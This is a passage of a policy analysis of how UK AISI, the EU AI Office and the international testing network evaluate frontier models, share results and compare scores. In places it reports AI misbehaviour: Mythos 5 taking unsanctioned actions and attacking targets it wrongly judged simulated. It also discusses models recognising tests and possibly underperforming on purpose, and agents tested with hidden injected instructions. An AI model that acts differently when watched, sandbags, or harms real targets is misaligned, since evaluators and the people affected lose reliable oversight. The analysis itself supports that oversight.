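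American security concerns became more important over the summer. In June, a US official said that Mythos had found weaknesses in classified government systems during an authorised test (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). A government that has just learned this will want to repair those systems before testers in other countries get the same tool. That motive explains a delay of weeks better than a lasting refusal. It also applies to allies as much as to anyone else, which explains why AISI's good record did not protect it in September.

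The EU's legal position did not help it get access in April. Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the AI Act, told Politico that the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not put the model on the market. If it had, the company would have had binding duties. However, the Commission's guidelines treat even a developer's internal use of a model as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a product or service in the EU or affects people's rights there. Either way, the AI Office could not enforce any of this until 2 August.

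Caroli's point became much weaker once Anthropic released Fable 5, which BDM describes as the public version of Mythos 5. If the two are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic sells Fable 5 in the EU, the model has been on the market since June. The AI Office could then use its power of access to examine the model without those safeguards. The same would apply to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released alongside Fable 5.1. Only a model with no public version, such as Mythos Preview in April, would clearly fall outside that power.

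The Office's new powers may have helped ENISA get access to Mythos 5, which it received less than six weeks after they took effect. But Anthropic had promised the access in June, and American restrictions on foreign users had been an obstacle for part of the time. Tweakers' *Europese cyberwaakhond kan Mythos 5 na maanden vertraging testen* reports that both Anthropic and the US government had limited access to Mythos. The timing therefore does not show that the new powers were the reason ENISA got access.

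### What AISI could have passed to the EU, and what it did

The EU received AISI's published report when everyone else did. The report was more useful than a press release because it gave the number of attempts, the token budgets, other models' results and the tests' main weaknesses. A BSI official could use it to tell German companies that poorly defended networks were at risk and which basic protections to check first.

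The AI Office probably used AISI's test too. Sioli told the Parliament in May, "In our analysis of the model, we have seen it presents significant capabilities". Her staff had no access to the model, so their analysis must have relied on other people's work, and AISI's was the obvious government test to consult.

The Office could not tell from the report whether Anthropic was managing the risks well. AISI had measured what the model could do when told to attack, but not how hard it was for a criminal to get past the safeguards. The tests also covered only hacking, and the report did not include the tasks or transcripts the Office would have needed to check the scores.

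AISI could also have shared its test methods. Its testing software is open source, and it has published a paper describing The Last Ones, so ENISA could have built a similar network. ENISA could then have practised on OpenAI's models and been ready when Mythos 5 arrived in September. With AISI's original files, it could have tested Mythos 5 on exactly the same attack to see how much the model had improved since April. The main risk for AISI would have been a leak of the solution.

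AISI's confidential findings would have been the most valuable to a defender, because transcripts of the three complete attacks would show which weaknesses the model exploited, in what order, and where an alarm could have stopped it. But AISI had the model only because Anthropic chose to provide it, so in practice Anthropic would have had to approve sharing the findings.

The only information about Mythos that AISI is publicly known to have given the EU is what it published for everyone: the April report, the May update and the August account of the incident. None of the European officials quoted in the April and May press accounts mentions a private briefing from AISI. One may still have taken place, since governments seldom announce such exchanges. But the Dutch agency complained that it lacked technical details, so it probably hadn't received them from the UK.

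An agency without access could also wait for a comparable model it can download. AISI found that the best downloadable models trail closed ones by four to seven months, which suggests that anyone could run a model comparable to Mythos Preview by about the end of 2026. That helps researchers, but it's little use to defenders, because attackers can download the model on the same day.

The US is also publishing fewer evaluation results. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, to stop publishing its reports. If this continues, AISI's publications will be one of the few government sources on new American models that the EU can read, and any interruption in AISI's access to those models will affect the EU as well as the UK.

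### AISI's staff, money and legal position

AISI has a hundred or more technical staff. It also has £100 million in public funding, according to The Decoder, which does not say how many years this covers. Bloomberg describes AISI as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks it has more overall capacity than CAISI.

Part of AISI's advantage is in hiring. It can pay more than normal civil service rates and has recruited well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that its salaries are below those in the private sector. The AI Office has rigid pay scales and an internal procedure that can take months, so candidates may accept another job before it is finished. Some of the Office's key leadership posts were vacant in autumn 2025. These problems are probably easier to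 solve than the shortage of specialists, because the Commission can change its own procedures.

In April, The Decoder counted at least 16 models that AISI had tested. Only three were leading models that had not yet been launched, so on those figures most of its tests did not depend on early access. But the early tests are disproportionately important, because only they give a developer time to fix a problem before release.

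Early access is voluntary, so OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have broken any legal duty if they agreed to wait for the US review. Developers can also influence what evaluators publish. On 30 November, the MP Liam Byrne told the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. He did not name the evaluator. AISI could face the same pressure because it also depends on the company's goodwill.

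Changing this would require legislation. The government has warmed to the idea of compulsory checks but has not committed to a law. Prime Minister Andy Burnham, giving evidence to a committee of MPs, quoted a letter he had just received from AISI's directors (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) warned that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

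He then set out four principles. People should stay in control of AI at every level. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the laboratories. Governments should try to get as much benefit as possible from AI while limiting its dangers.

The principle of independent checks could become a legal right to test models, but Burnham presented all four principles as the start of a conversation about global rules. None of them commits the government to a bill or gives AISI a new power. According to *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026), he wants to win over other countries before the G20 summit that Britain will host in Manchester in November 2027. A British law that waited for international agreement would therefore probably be at least a year away.

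### Whether access should be compulsory

Mythos 5.1 strengthens the case for a legal right of access. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute relying on developers to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and called for mandatory independent testing. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had already told Politico in April that he was deeply concerned that companies rather than regulators were deciding how to handle the risks of Mythos.

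Requiring developers to provide their models would also protect AISI's independence, because its staff could publish awkward findings without worrying about losing access. The institute published its August report even though the findings embarrassed two developers it depends on. A month later, it lost early access to a new model from one of them. The two events may well be unconnected, but AISI's staff cannot be sure, and they may hesitate to publish the next awkward finding.

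A third benefit is fairness between developers. Under a voluntary system, a company that lets AISI test a model for several weeks may fall behind a competitor that refuses. If the law required every developer to allow the same tests, cooperating would no longer put a company at a disadvantage.

The first argument against a British law requiring tests is that most of the leading developers are American, and the law would be easiest to enforce against models on sale in Britain. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to American organisations, so such a law might have covered Fable 5.1 and missed Mythos 5.1, the more dangerous version. A developer that disliked the tests could also launch later in Britain, or not at all, and British customers would lose out.

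British law also cannot overrule the US government, which used export restrictions in June to cut off foreign users. If it did the same to foreign testers, a company ordered by Britain to hand over a model and by the US not to would almost certainly obey the US. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argues that the US government increasingly sees its lead in AI as a security asset, and may see testing by a British-led network of institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He wrote that any British AI strategy relying on AISI for more than the next two years "is unserious". The October reversal suggests he was too pessimistic about the US government's willingness to share, though it also confirms how much depends on that government.

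Voluntary access can also be better than access required by law. In the tests that led to the July incident, AISI had some of the models' safety filters switched off. A company that wants to know its model's weaknesses may allow this and answer the testers' questions. A law could require access without filters, as the EU's rules do, but it could not make engineers helpful, and a company that is only complying may provide the minimum and send lawyers to meet the testers.

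Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make AISI less dependent on early access. They suggest that AISI do more research on neglected problems, such as how to identify AI agents and trace what they do, and help British testing companies become trusted suppliers. They also think AISI could act as an honest broker between countries because it belongs to neither the US nor China. This work would be useful whatever happens to early access, but it would not show the British government what an unreleased model can do.

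The EU's experience suggests that a legal power to evaluate models is worth having but does little by itself. The AI Office gained that power in August, but the EU's access to Mythos 5 in September was negotiated, and it went to an agency without the power. A British power would help most if a developer refused access for commercial reasons or to avoid criticism, and least if the US government ordered the refusal. On the available evidence, the trouble in autumn 2026 came mainly from the US government, so a British law would probably not have prevented it.

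Burnham suggests placing independent experts inside the laboratories, where they would see models during development, even those not on sale in Britain. But OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so British experts could do this work only if the US government let them.

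## Joint testing by government institutes and what makes results comparable

The AI Office, France and the UK compare their testing methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Network has published three joint exercises, in which several institutes tested the same models and looked at why their results differed. These exercises are the best public evidence of what one institute needs to know before it can use another's score.

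### The Network's members

The Network started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. It took its present name at a December 2025 meeting in San Diego, where the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

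The AI Office represents the EU. France also has its own seat and takes part through INESIA, its network of public testing bodies. The other 26 member states have no seat, so a German or Spanish authority that wants the details of a joint test has to ask the AI Office or INESIA, or rely on the published report.

The Network has no power to obtain models from developers. Its exercises have mostly used models whose weights anyone can download.

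### The 2024 pilot: one model and three scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama-3.1 405B. They chose well-known public tests, some of them too easy to reveal much about a strong model. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) explains that the aim was to learn how to test jointly.

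One test, GSM8K, consists of school maths problems. All three teams gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The US team measured a score of 96.4%, the British team 94.8% and the Singapore team 89.9%. To find out why the scores differed, the teams exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to limits on the length of the model's reasoning and to how their software extracted the final answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

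The teams could rule out that Singapore had tested a weaker version of the model because they had each other's logs. Someone who had seen only the original scores might have concluded that it had.

In the second test, SQuAD2.0, the model is given questions about a passage of text. Some can't be answered from the passage, to test whether the model makes things up. The teams deliberately used different prompts for this test.

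| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | Score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| US | None | Yes | Detailed and tuned to the test | 82.7 |

The F1 score combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it includes. All of these scores are correct. The American figure comes closest to what the model can do with careful prompting, which matters to someone worried about a skilled attacker. The British figure may be a better guide to what an ordinary user gets from a plain question.

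The US institute also tested the model in 14 languages. The model did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were all in English, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages.

### The 2025 language exercise

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the next exercise, whose first results came out in February 2025. The institutes tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, including English, French, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts to see whether the models' safeguards worked equally well in each language. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaks.

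Singapore ran the models in all ten languages. Another AI model graded the answers, and people who knew each language then graded them again. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by the human grades, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%, but it does not identify which model got which score. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. The Korean team found 127 cases in which an attack worked in either Korean or English but not both, and in 98 of them the attack worked only in Korean.

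The AI grader disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15% of the Telugu ones and 8.3% of the French ones. Often the AI grader accepted an answer because it began with a warning, even though the harmful information followed. The two models' average scores were only 11.4 points apart. If one institute had relied on the AI grader and another on Japanese speakers, the difference in grading could have been as large as the difference between the models.

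Translation caused other problems. One English prompt asked the model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that means "copy", which sounds innocent. National law can also change what counts as a good answer. Some prompts asked for help infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's poems. The Canadian team pointed out that this copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. It lasts until the end of 2035 in the EU and the UK, so an answer that fails the test there could be harmless in Canada.

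The exercise also included hacking tests of Mistral Large. The UK ran Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges, and an internal test set supplied by France, while Japan and South Korea provided translations. This time the institutes agreed on the prompts in advance, which shortened the review afterwards, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). France set a useful precedent by letting another country's institute run a test that France had developed for its own use.

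### The 2025 agent exercise

In July 2025, every member except the US took part in an exercise on AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of tests, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on hacking.

Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks. Two unnamed models each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools such as email and banking. Some tasks openly asked for something criminal. Others were harmless, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction. A third group was ambiguous, such as a request to send a document to a person who shared a name with someone else.

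The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. Agents failed a task if they did something dangerous, but also if they refused a harmless request, so the 46% does not mean that the larger model was unsafe more than half the time. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks.

A safe result could also be misleading. In Farsi, the agents often started a harmful task but could not finish it because they struggled with the translated tools. The Canadian team therefore expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as their abilities improved.

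AISI led the hacking tests. It ran them with the AI Office and Australia, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). They tested two open models, labelled E and F, on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier set of 79 challenges. The standard set-up allowed ten attempts at each task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench, and Model F succeeded in 56.5% and 8.2%.

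The institutes then changed one setting at a time.

- Temperature controls how random a model's output is. Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39% when the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while Model F's hardly changed. Two other settings, which limited how unlikely a word the model could choose, were stricter for Model F and may explain the difference. Another institute would therefore need all three settings, not just the temperature.
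- Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, which suggests that the budget was too small. But doubling the budget made almost no difference, because the model was mostly repeating itself.
- Scores fell slightly when the testers removed one of the agents' main tools, since the agents usually found a way round. On Intercode, however, Model F used 120 times as many tokens without its Python tool.
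- Changing the prompts had no significant effect, although different prompts had produced gaps of up to nine points in the 2024 pilot.

Faults in the test environment also lowered the scores. The testers found signs of such faults in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. The instructions for one task called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

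These findings apply to the models of the time. The exercise suggested that 2.5 million tokens were more than enough, but less than a year later Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million. Institutes have to find the right token budget again for each generation of models.

### Who ran the tests, and the guidance of 2026

The agent exercise is the most recent one the Network has published. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what each member did in the three exercises, and distinguishes between deciding what to test and controlling the computers, money and access needed to run the test. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks and their tools for the agent exercise, but there is no record of it running a model.

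Adan and colleagues cite the AI Office as an example of an institute that runs tests designed by others. This may slightly understate its role, because the three institutes that ran the hacking tests each varied some of the settings. The distinction still matters for sharing results, because an institute that has only graded answers may be unable to repeat a test when it doubts the result. The AI Office has shown that it can run AISI's kind of hacking test, but it has had less practice deciding what such a test should measure.

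In February 2026 the Network published a list of agreed practices and open questions on automated testing, which NIST announced in the United States in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. When members met in Seoul in July, the Network published its first best practice guidance, a fuller document that covers the choice of tests, comparable settings and scoring, elicitation and record-keeping.

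The guidance is mainly for independent evaluators and is not a formal technical standard. If private laboratories follow it, the AI Office will find their reports easier to compare, whichever developer paid for them.

According to UK AISI, three members published papers alongside it. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods, but withhold details such as dangerous data sets and working jailbreaks. INESIA advised evaluators with little time or money to ask first which decision the test will inform and what result would change it. Singapore's paper, on testing complete systems rather than models, is probably the most useful of the three for national market surveillance authorities.

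### What has to match

If two institutes have both kept good records, they can correct for some differences in their settings after testing, but other differences require running the test again.

| Setting | What to record | Can the institutes correct for a difference later? |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact version, date and hosting service | No |
| Safeguards | Which filters and refusals were active | No |
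| Elicitation | Full prompts, worked examples, temperature and related settings | No |
| Tools | Every tool, internet access and any known faults | No |
| Token budget | The limit, and the tokens used in each attempt | Yes, down to the smaller budget |
| Attempts | The result of each attempt at each task | Yes, down to the smaller number |
| Scoring | Criteria, who or what graded, and cases left out | Yes, by grading the transcripts again |
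| Language | Language of the tasks, tools and examples, and who checked the translation | No |

The settings that cannot be corrected are the most serious problem for an authority without access to the model. In spring 2026, the AI Office could not have rerun Mythos Preview with different tools or with its safeguards on, however detailed AISI's records were.

The July incident at AISI shows how much test conditions can affect results. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, with the safeguards of Anthropic's general-release models switched off and internet access deliberately allowed. A regulator therefore cannot tell from this result how often Fable 5, the public version, would do the same with its safeguards on. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its hacking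 tests, so its scores from before and after the change may not be comparable.

Correcting for the token budget is fairly simple. Seah and colleagues recorded how many tokens each attempt used. To estimate the score under a smaller budget, they counted only the successes achieved within it. This gave them estimates for limits from 10,000 to 5 million tokens without running the models again. The method cannot show what a model would have done with more tokens than it had.

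An institute that has the result of every attempt can work out both the average success rate and the chance of at least one success, which can be very different. For a model that solved a task in three of ten attempts, the average is 30%. The chance that five of those ten attempts, picked at random, include a success is 1 − C(7,5)/C(10,5) = 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. Here C(7,5) is the number of ways to choose five attempts from the seven failures, and C(10,5) is the number of ways to choose five from all ten.

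Scores can be inconsistent even within one document. The report on the agent exercise gives two pass rates for the larger model in English, 57.1% in the Canadian team's chapter and 60% in the French team's. Perhaps one team left out the tasks that nobody could grade. The three-point gap hardly matters here, but it would if a regulator had set a limit of 58%.

### Inspect, and what a shared tool leaves open

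Inspect, AISI's open-source testing framework, solves some of these problems. A test in Inspect consists mainly of a set of tasks, a procedure for attempting them and a scoring rule. The software runs the test and logs the model's messages, tool use and scores. An institute that receives the files can run the same test on another model or read the log task by task.

The Network's members have used Inspect since the 2024 pilot, alongside Moonshot, a toolkit from Singapore. The UK ran the language exercise's hacking tests in Inspect, and AISI helped the institutes in the agent exercise fit their models' output to Inspect's format. Independent evaluators also use Inspect. In June 2026, UK AISI began publishing other parts of its evaluation software under the name Engineering Playbook.

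Two institutes using Inspect can still get different scores, so they have to agree on the prompts, token limit, model version and grader. Using the same software also does not establish whether a test measures the right thing, or what score should worry a regulator.

Using the same tools and tasks also has a drawback. If three institutes run the same files, they will all make the same mistake about "encrypt.txt", and their matching results will look like confirmation. In the 2024 pilot, the teams noticed the problem with Singapore's score because they had set up their tests separately and got different results.

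The institutes could have both advantages if they used common files for most tests and had a second team build important tests from scratch. The second build would cost more, so it makes most sense for tests whose results might lead to a fine or a withdrawal.

### How large a gap has to be

Even with identical settings, two scores will usually differ a little by chance. Suppose AISI scores a model at 62% and the AI Office scores it at 74%. Whether chance could explain this 12-point gap depends largely on the number of tasks.

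If each institute used its own independent tasks, drawn from the same kind of material, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two scores and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tasks. The standard error is the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce.

With 50 tasks each, the standard error of the difference between scores of 62% and 74% is √(0.62 × 0.38/50 + 0.74 × 0.26/50) ≈ 0.093, or about 9 percentage points. The 12-point gap is only 1.3 times the standard error. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five, so the institutes have no good reason to look for another cause.

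With 500 tasks each, the standard error falls to about 3 points, and the 12-point gap is four times as large. Chance would produce such a gap less than once in 10,000 times, so the institutes should compare their settings, starting with the ones in the table above. With about 115 tasks each, a 12-point gap would just reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, 1.96 standard errors.

Repeating a task adds less information than adding a new one, because a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. The effective number of tasks is the total number of attempts divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per task and ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same task. With 50 tasks, ten attempts each and a correlation of 0.5, that is 500/5.5, or about 91, and the standard error is about 7 points. Similarly, Seah and colleagues found that the uncertainty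 in their scores fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

If both institutes used the same 50 tasks, they can learn more by comparing results task by task than by comparing overall scores. At 62% and 74%, AISI's runs solved 31 tasks and the AI Office's solved 37. The AI Office's runs may have solved the same 31 and six more. If chance alone decided which institute's run succeeded on each of those six, all six would favour the same institute only about 3% of the time. Or the AI Office's runs may have solved ten tasks that AISI's missed, and missed four that AISI's solved. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time. The overall scores are the same in both cases, so the institutes need to exchange the results for each task.

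The same check applies to the 2024 maths scores. After the corrections, the British score was 94.8% with a margin of 0.6, and the American score was 96.4% with a margin of 0.5. If those margins are standard errors, as their size suggests, the standard error of the difference is √(0.6² + 0.5²), or about 0.8 points. The gap of 1.6 points is twice that, so a small difference in method may remain.

### Models that recognise a test

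None of these checks helps if a model behaves differently because it recognises the test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such an evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend when it has the chance not to.

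The model can consider the possibility and carry on as before, so it did not necessarily behave differently in 96% of cases. A LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), describes how Anthropic tried to get closer to measuring the effect on behaviour by examining the model's internal states during its own tests. Anthropic found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the choices changed, or in which direction.

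A model might behave better because it suspects that someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nothing is real, and it is hard to guess which. In the agent exercise, one model created a false identity for a US social security application and added a reminder to use such simulations responsibly.

Mythos 5 reasoned in a similar way during AISI's July incident, when its targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues later recreated the situation in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers, and they advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if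 the model believed it was in a simulation.

Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model suspected it was being tested. Suppose AISI runs a model 500 times and sees no misbehaviour. If the runs are independent, it can say with 95% confidence that the true rate under those conditions is below 0.6%. But if the model suspected a test in 96% of the runs, it behaved without that suspicion in only 20. No misbehaviour in 20 runs shows only that the rate is below about 14%. An authority that received only the 0.6% figure would be far too confident about how the model behaves with ordinary users.

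The AI Office could not solve this by repeating AISI's test. The model would probably recognise the test again, and the two institutes' results would agree for that reason. More runs would make the result more precise but no more realistic. If the institutes built different environments, one might look less real and be easier for the model to recognise, so their results could differ even if both were correct. In the agent exercise, for example, a simulated search tool did not accept the commands that the real one does.

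This problem affects tests of ability less when the model succeeds. Mythos Preview could not have taken over AISI's simulated company network without the necessary skills, even if it recognised that the network was simulated. A failure is harder to interpret because a model that recognises a test might deliberately perform below its ability.

An institute that shares a result about a model's behaviour should therefore say how often the model suspected a test and report those runs separately. It should also include the model's written reasoning, so that others can see what made the model suspect a test. Better still, it could vary how realistic the environment is and measure whether the behaviour changes.

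A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. Evaluators can look for this inside the model, as Anthropic did, but they need its weights or the developer's help. The Commission can demand the weights of a model on the EU market, whereas AISI has to ask for them. If the AI Office hired people with the necessary skills, it could produce evidence of such recognition that AISI might be unable to get.

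## The UK's agreements with the EU and with individual countries on AI testing

Apart from the International Network's joint exercises, the AI Office and AISI have announced no arrangement to test models together or exchange results. In 2026 the British government made agreements on AI testing with Australia, Germany, Canada and Norway, and in November it agreed with the EU to launch a broader Digital Partnership. As far as the published texts show, none of these agreements requires anyone to share test results.

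### The summit of November 2026

EU and British leaders met in Brussels on 20 November 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026) describes the meeting as their second summit, after one in May 2025. The leaders recognised AI's "transformative potential" for the global economy and promised to promote its safe and responsible development and use before the UK takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, according to Edwicker (2026) in *FAQ*, a guide by the campaign group Best for Britain. They also intend to launch the Digital Partnership early in 2027.

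The partnership could cover AI safety, along with digital wallets, quantum computing and secure connectivity. But the two sides have yet to settle how it will work, according to Shepherd's *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders* (2026). Neither Shepherd nor Edwicker mentions a commitment to exchange evaluation results, rules for handling confidential information, or a role for AISI or the AI Office. The Cabinet Office's *UK/EU Summit 2026* (2026) lists separate government explainers on the summit's food, carbon-trading and youth agreements, but none on the Digital Partnership.

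The leaders also said they would cooperate on science and technology "while safeguarding our regulatory autonomy", meaning that each side keeps the right to make its own rules. By contrast, under the food agreement from the same summit, the UK will change its food rules to follow the EU's. Each side could still choose to rely on the other's AI test results, but a duty to accept them would be much harder to reconcile with regulatory autonomy.

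The EU's partnership with Canada shows what the British one might produce and how long that might take. The EU and Canada launched it in November 2023. Its council first met on 8 December 2025 in Montréal, with Virkkunen as a co-chair, according to the Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership* (2025). The two sides signed an agreement on AI there, according to MLex's *AI, digital identity systems cooperation agreed under EU-Canada partnership* (2025). At the same pace, a British agreement on AI would come in early 2029, long after the models that AISI and the AI Office are testing now have gone out of date.

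The UK has taken part in Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, since January 2024 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). British and EU researchers can therefore already apply together for money to develop new tests, which they could publish for both authorities to use.

### Four agreements with individual countries

Liz Kendall, then the British technology secretary, said that many countries wanted to learn from AISI's April 2026 test of Mythos Preview and that the UK would work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

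Australia signed a memorandum of understanding with the UK on 25 May. Under it, AISI and the Australian AI Safety Institute will share information about what advanced models can do, work on good testing practice and may exchange staff, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) also lists joint research. Australia was still setting up its institute at the time, so AISI will probably give more than it receives at first.

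The German agreement, also from 2026, is a joint statement, which the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce reproduces in *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*. The two governments promise to share best practice on evaluation, including on what advanced AI means for cybersecurity, and to align their research priorities. The statement supports a science partnership under the friendship treaty that the two countries signed in London on 17 July 2025. According to the Bundestag's summary, the treaty covers subjects from defence to culture. The detail on AI testing is in the joint statement.

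Canada and the UK announced a renewed AI security partnership on 13 October. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will hold regular exchanges on models' abilities and evaluation methods, and will explore staff exchanges and "coordinated evaluation activities". They will also work on interoperable standards, so that each country can recognise the other's good security practices.

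UK and Norwegian ministers signed a statement of intent on 12 November. They "committed to explore" working together in several areas, from computing infrastructure to defence. One is for AISI and its counterpart, AI Norway, to share good practice in security and testing, partly through the two countries' cybersecurity agencies. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that it creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law.

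| Partner | Information | Methods | Staff exchange | Coordinated evaluations | Standards | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | Yes | Possible | Not mentioned, but joint research | Shared best practice only | No, by usual British practice for such memoranda |
| Germany | Yes | Yes | Exchange of expertise between teams | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No, a political statement |
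| Canada | Yes, including sensitive reports | Yes | To be explored | To be explored | Yes | No obligations announced |
| Norway | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | General cooperation | No, by an express clause |
| EU | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | No, a political statement |

The Canadian agreement goes furthest and is the only one of the four with an announced route for sharing sensitive findings. The UK and Canada can send these through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the US, Australia and New Zealand. Australia could presumably use the same route. No EU country belongs to the alliance, so AISI and the AI Office would need another route.

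Governments can sign non-binding agreements quickly and drop them easily. If Norway asks AISI for a report and AISI refuses, Norway can object but can't force AISI to share it. A binding treaty wouldn't by itself remove the main obstacle, which is that much of what AISI knows about unreleased models depends on developers voluntarily giving it access. If a treaty forced AISI to pass on everything it learned, developers might give it less access.

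### What Germany can agree on its own

On 8 June 2026, Germany's National Security Council decided to establish a German AI Safety and Security Institute. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei et al., 2026) reports that it started as a "virtual" institute in Berlin, drawing on staff from the cybersecurity agency BSI and the Federal Network Agency. It has no regulatory powers. In early August, a ministry spokesperson reportedly confirmed that the institute was already talking to its British and French counterparts and to the AI Office.

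Germany needs no permission from the EU for most of what it has agreed with the UK. The two institutes can compare methods, train each other's staff and test any model they can download. The German institute can also accept early access to a model if a developer offers it. It can advise the German government on threats to the country, because the EU treaties leave national security to each member state, so its questions may differ from the AI Office's. For example, a model that is unusually good at attacking software used mainly in German hospitals would be urgent for the German government, even if the AI Office didn't consider it a systemic risk for the whole EU market.

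Only the AI Office can enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models, so Germany can't promise the UK that an AISI result will count in an EU investigation, or use the AI Act to make a developer open its model to the two institutes. The EU treaties also bar a member state from making a binding international agreement on its own that could affect common EU rules. The German digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, acknowledged the limits in the joint statement by referring to "the competences attributed to the EU AI Office".

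Germany has more freedom with products that its own authorities supervise. If the Federal Network Agency found that a hiring tool discriminated against older women, it could warn a British regulator about the tool, subject to the confidentiality rules described below.

A finding that AISI shares with Germany might still reach the AI Office. The Federal Network Agency provides some of the German institute's staff and can ask the Commission to use its powers over a model when the agency's own supervisory work requires this. Pralle and colleagues warn that developers may worry about this. The joint statement doesn't promise that the institute will get AISI's consent before passing information to the agency or the Commission, so AISI would want that promise before sending Germany anything confidential about a developer.

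### The Oxford brief of March 2025

Thurnherr and colleagues, whose brief came out at Oxford a year and a half before the summit, gave the most detailed public account of what AISI and the AI Office could do together. They sorted possible joint work into four levels of engagement:

- Collaboration, in which staff from both bodies solve a problem together. The brief recommends it for developing standards and preparing for international meetings.
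- Coordination, in which each body adapts its work to the other's, for example by agreeing who evaluates which systems.
- Communication, in which each tells the other what it knows without expecting it to change its plans. This suits incident reports, since the two bodies may define an incident differently.
- Separation, in which each works alone, for example on tests of unreleased models that touch on national security.

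These levels describe how closely the two bodies cooperate but don't cover what each does with the other's results. Even if AISI and the AI Office ran a test together, the AI Office could still decide that the result was too weak to use.

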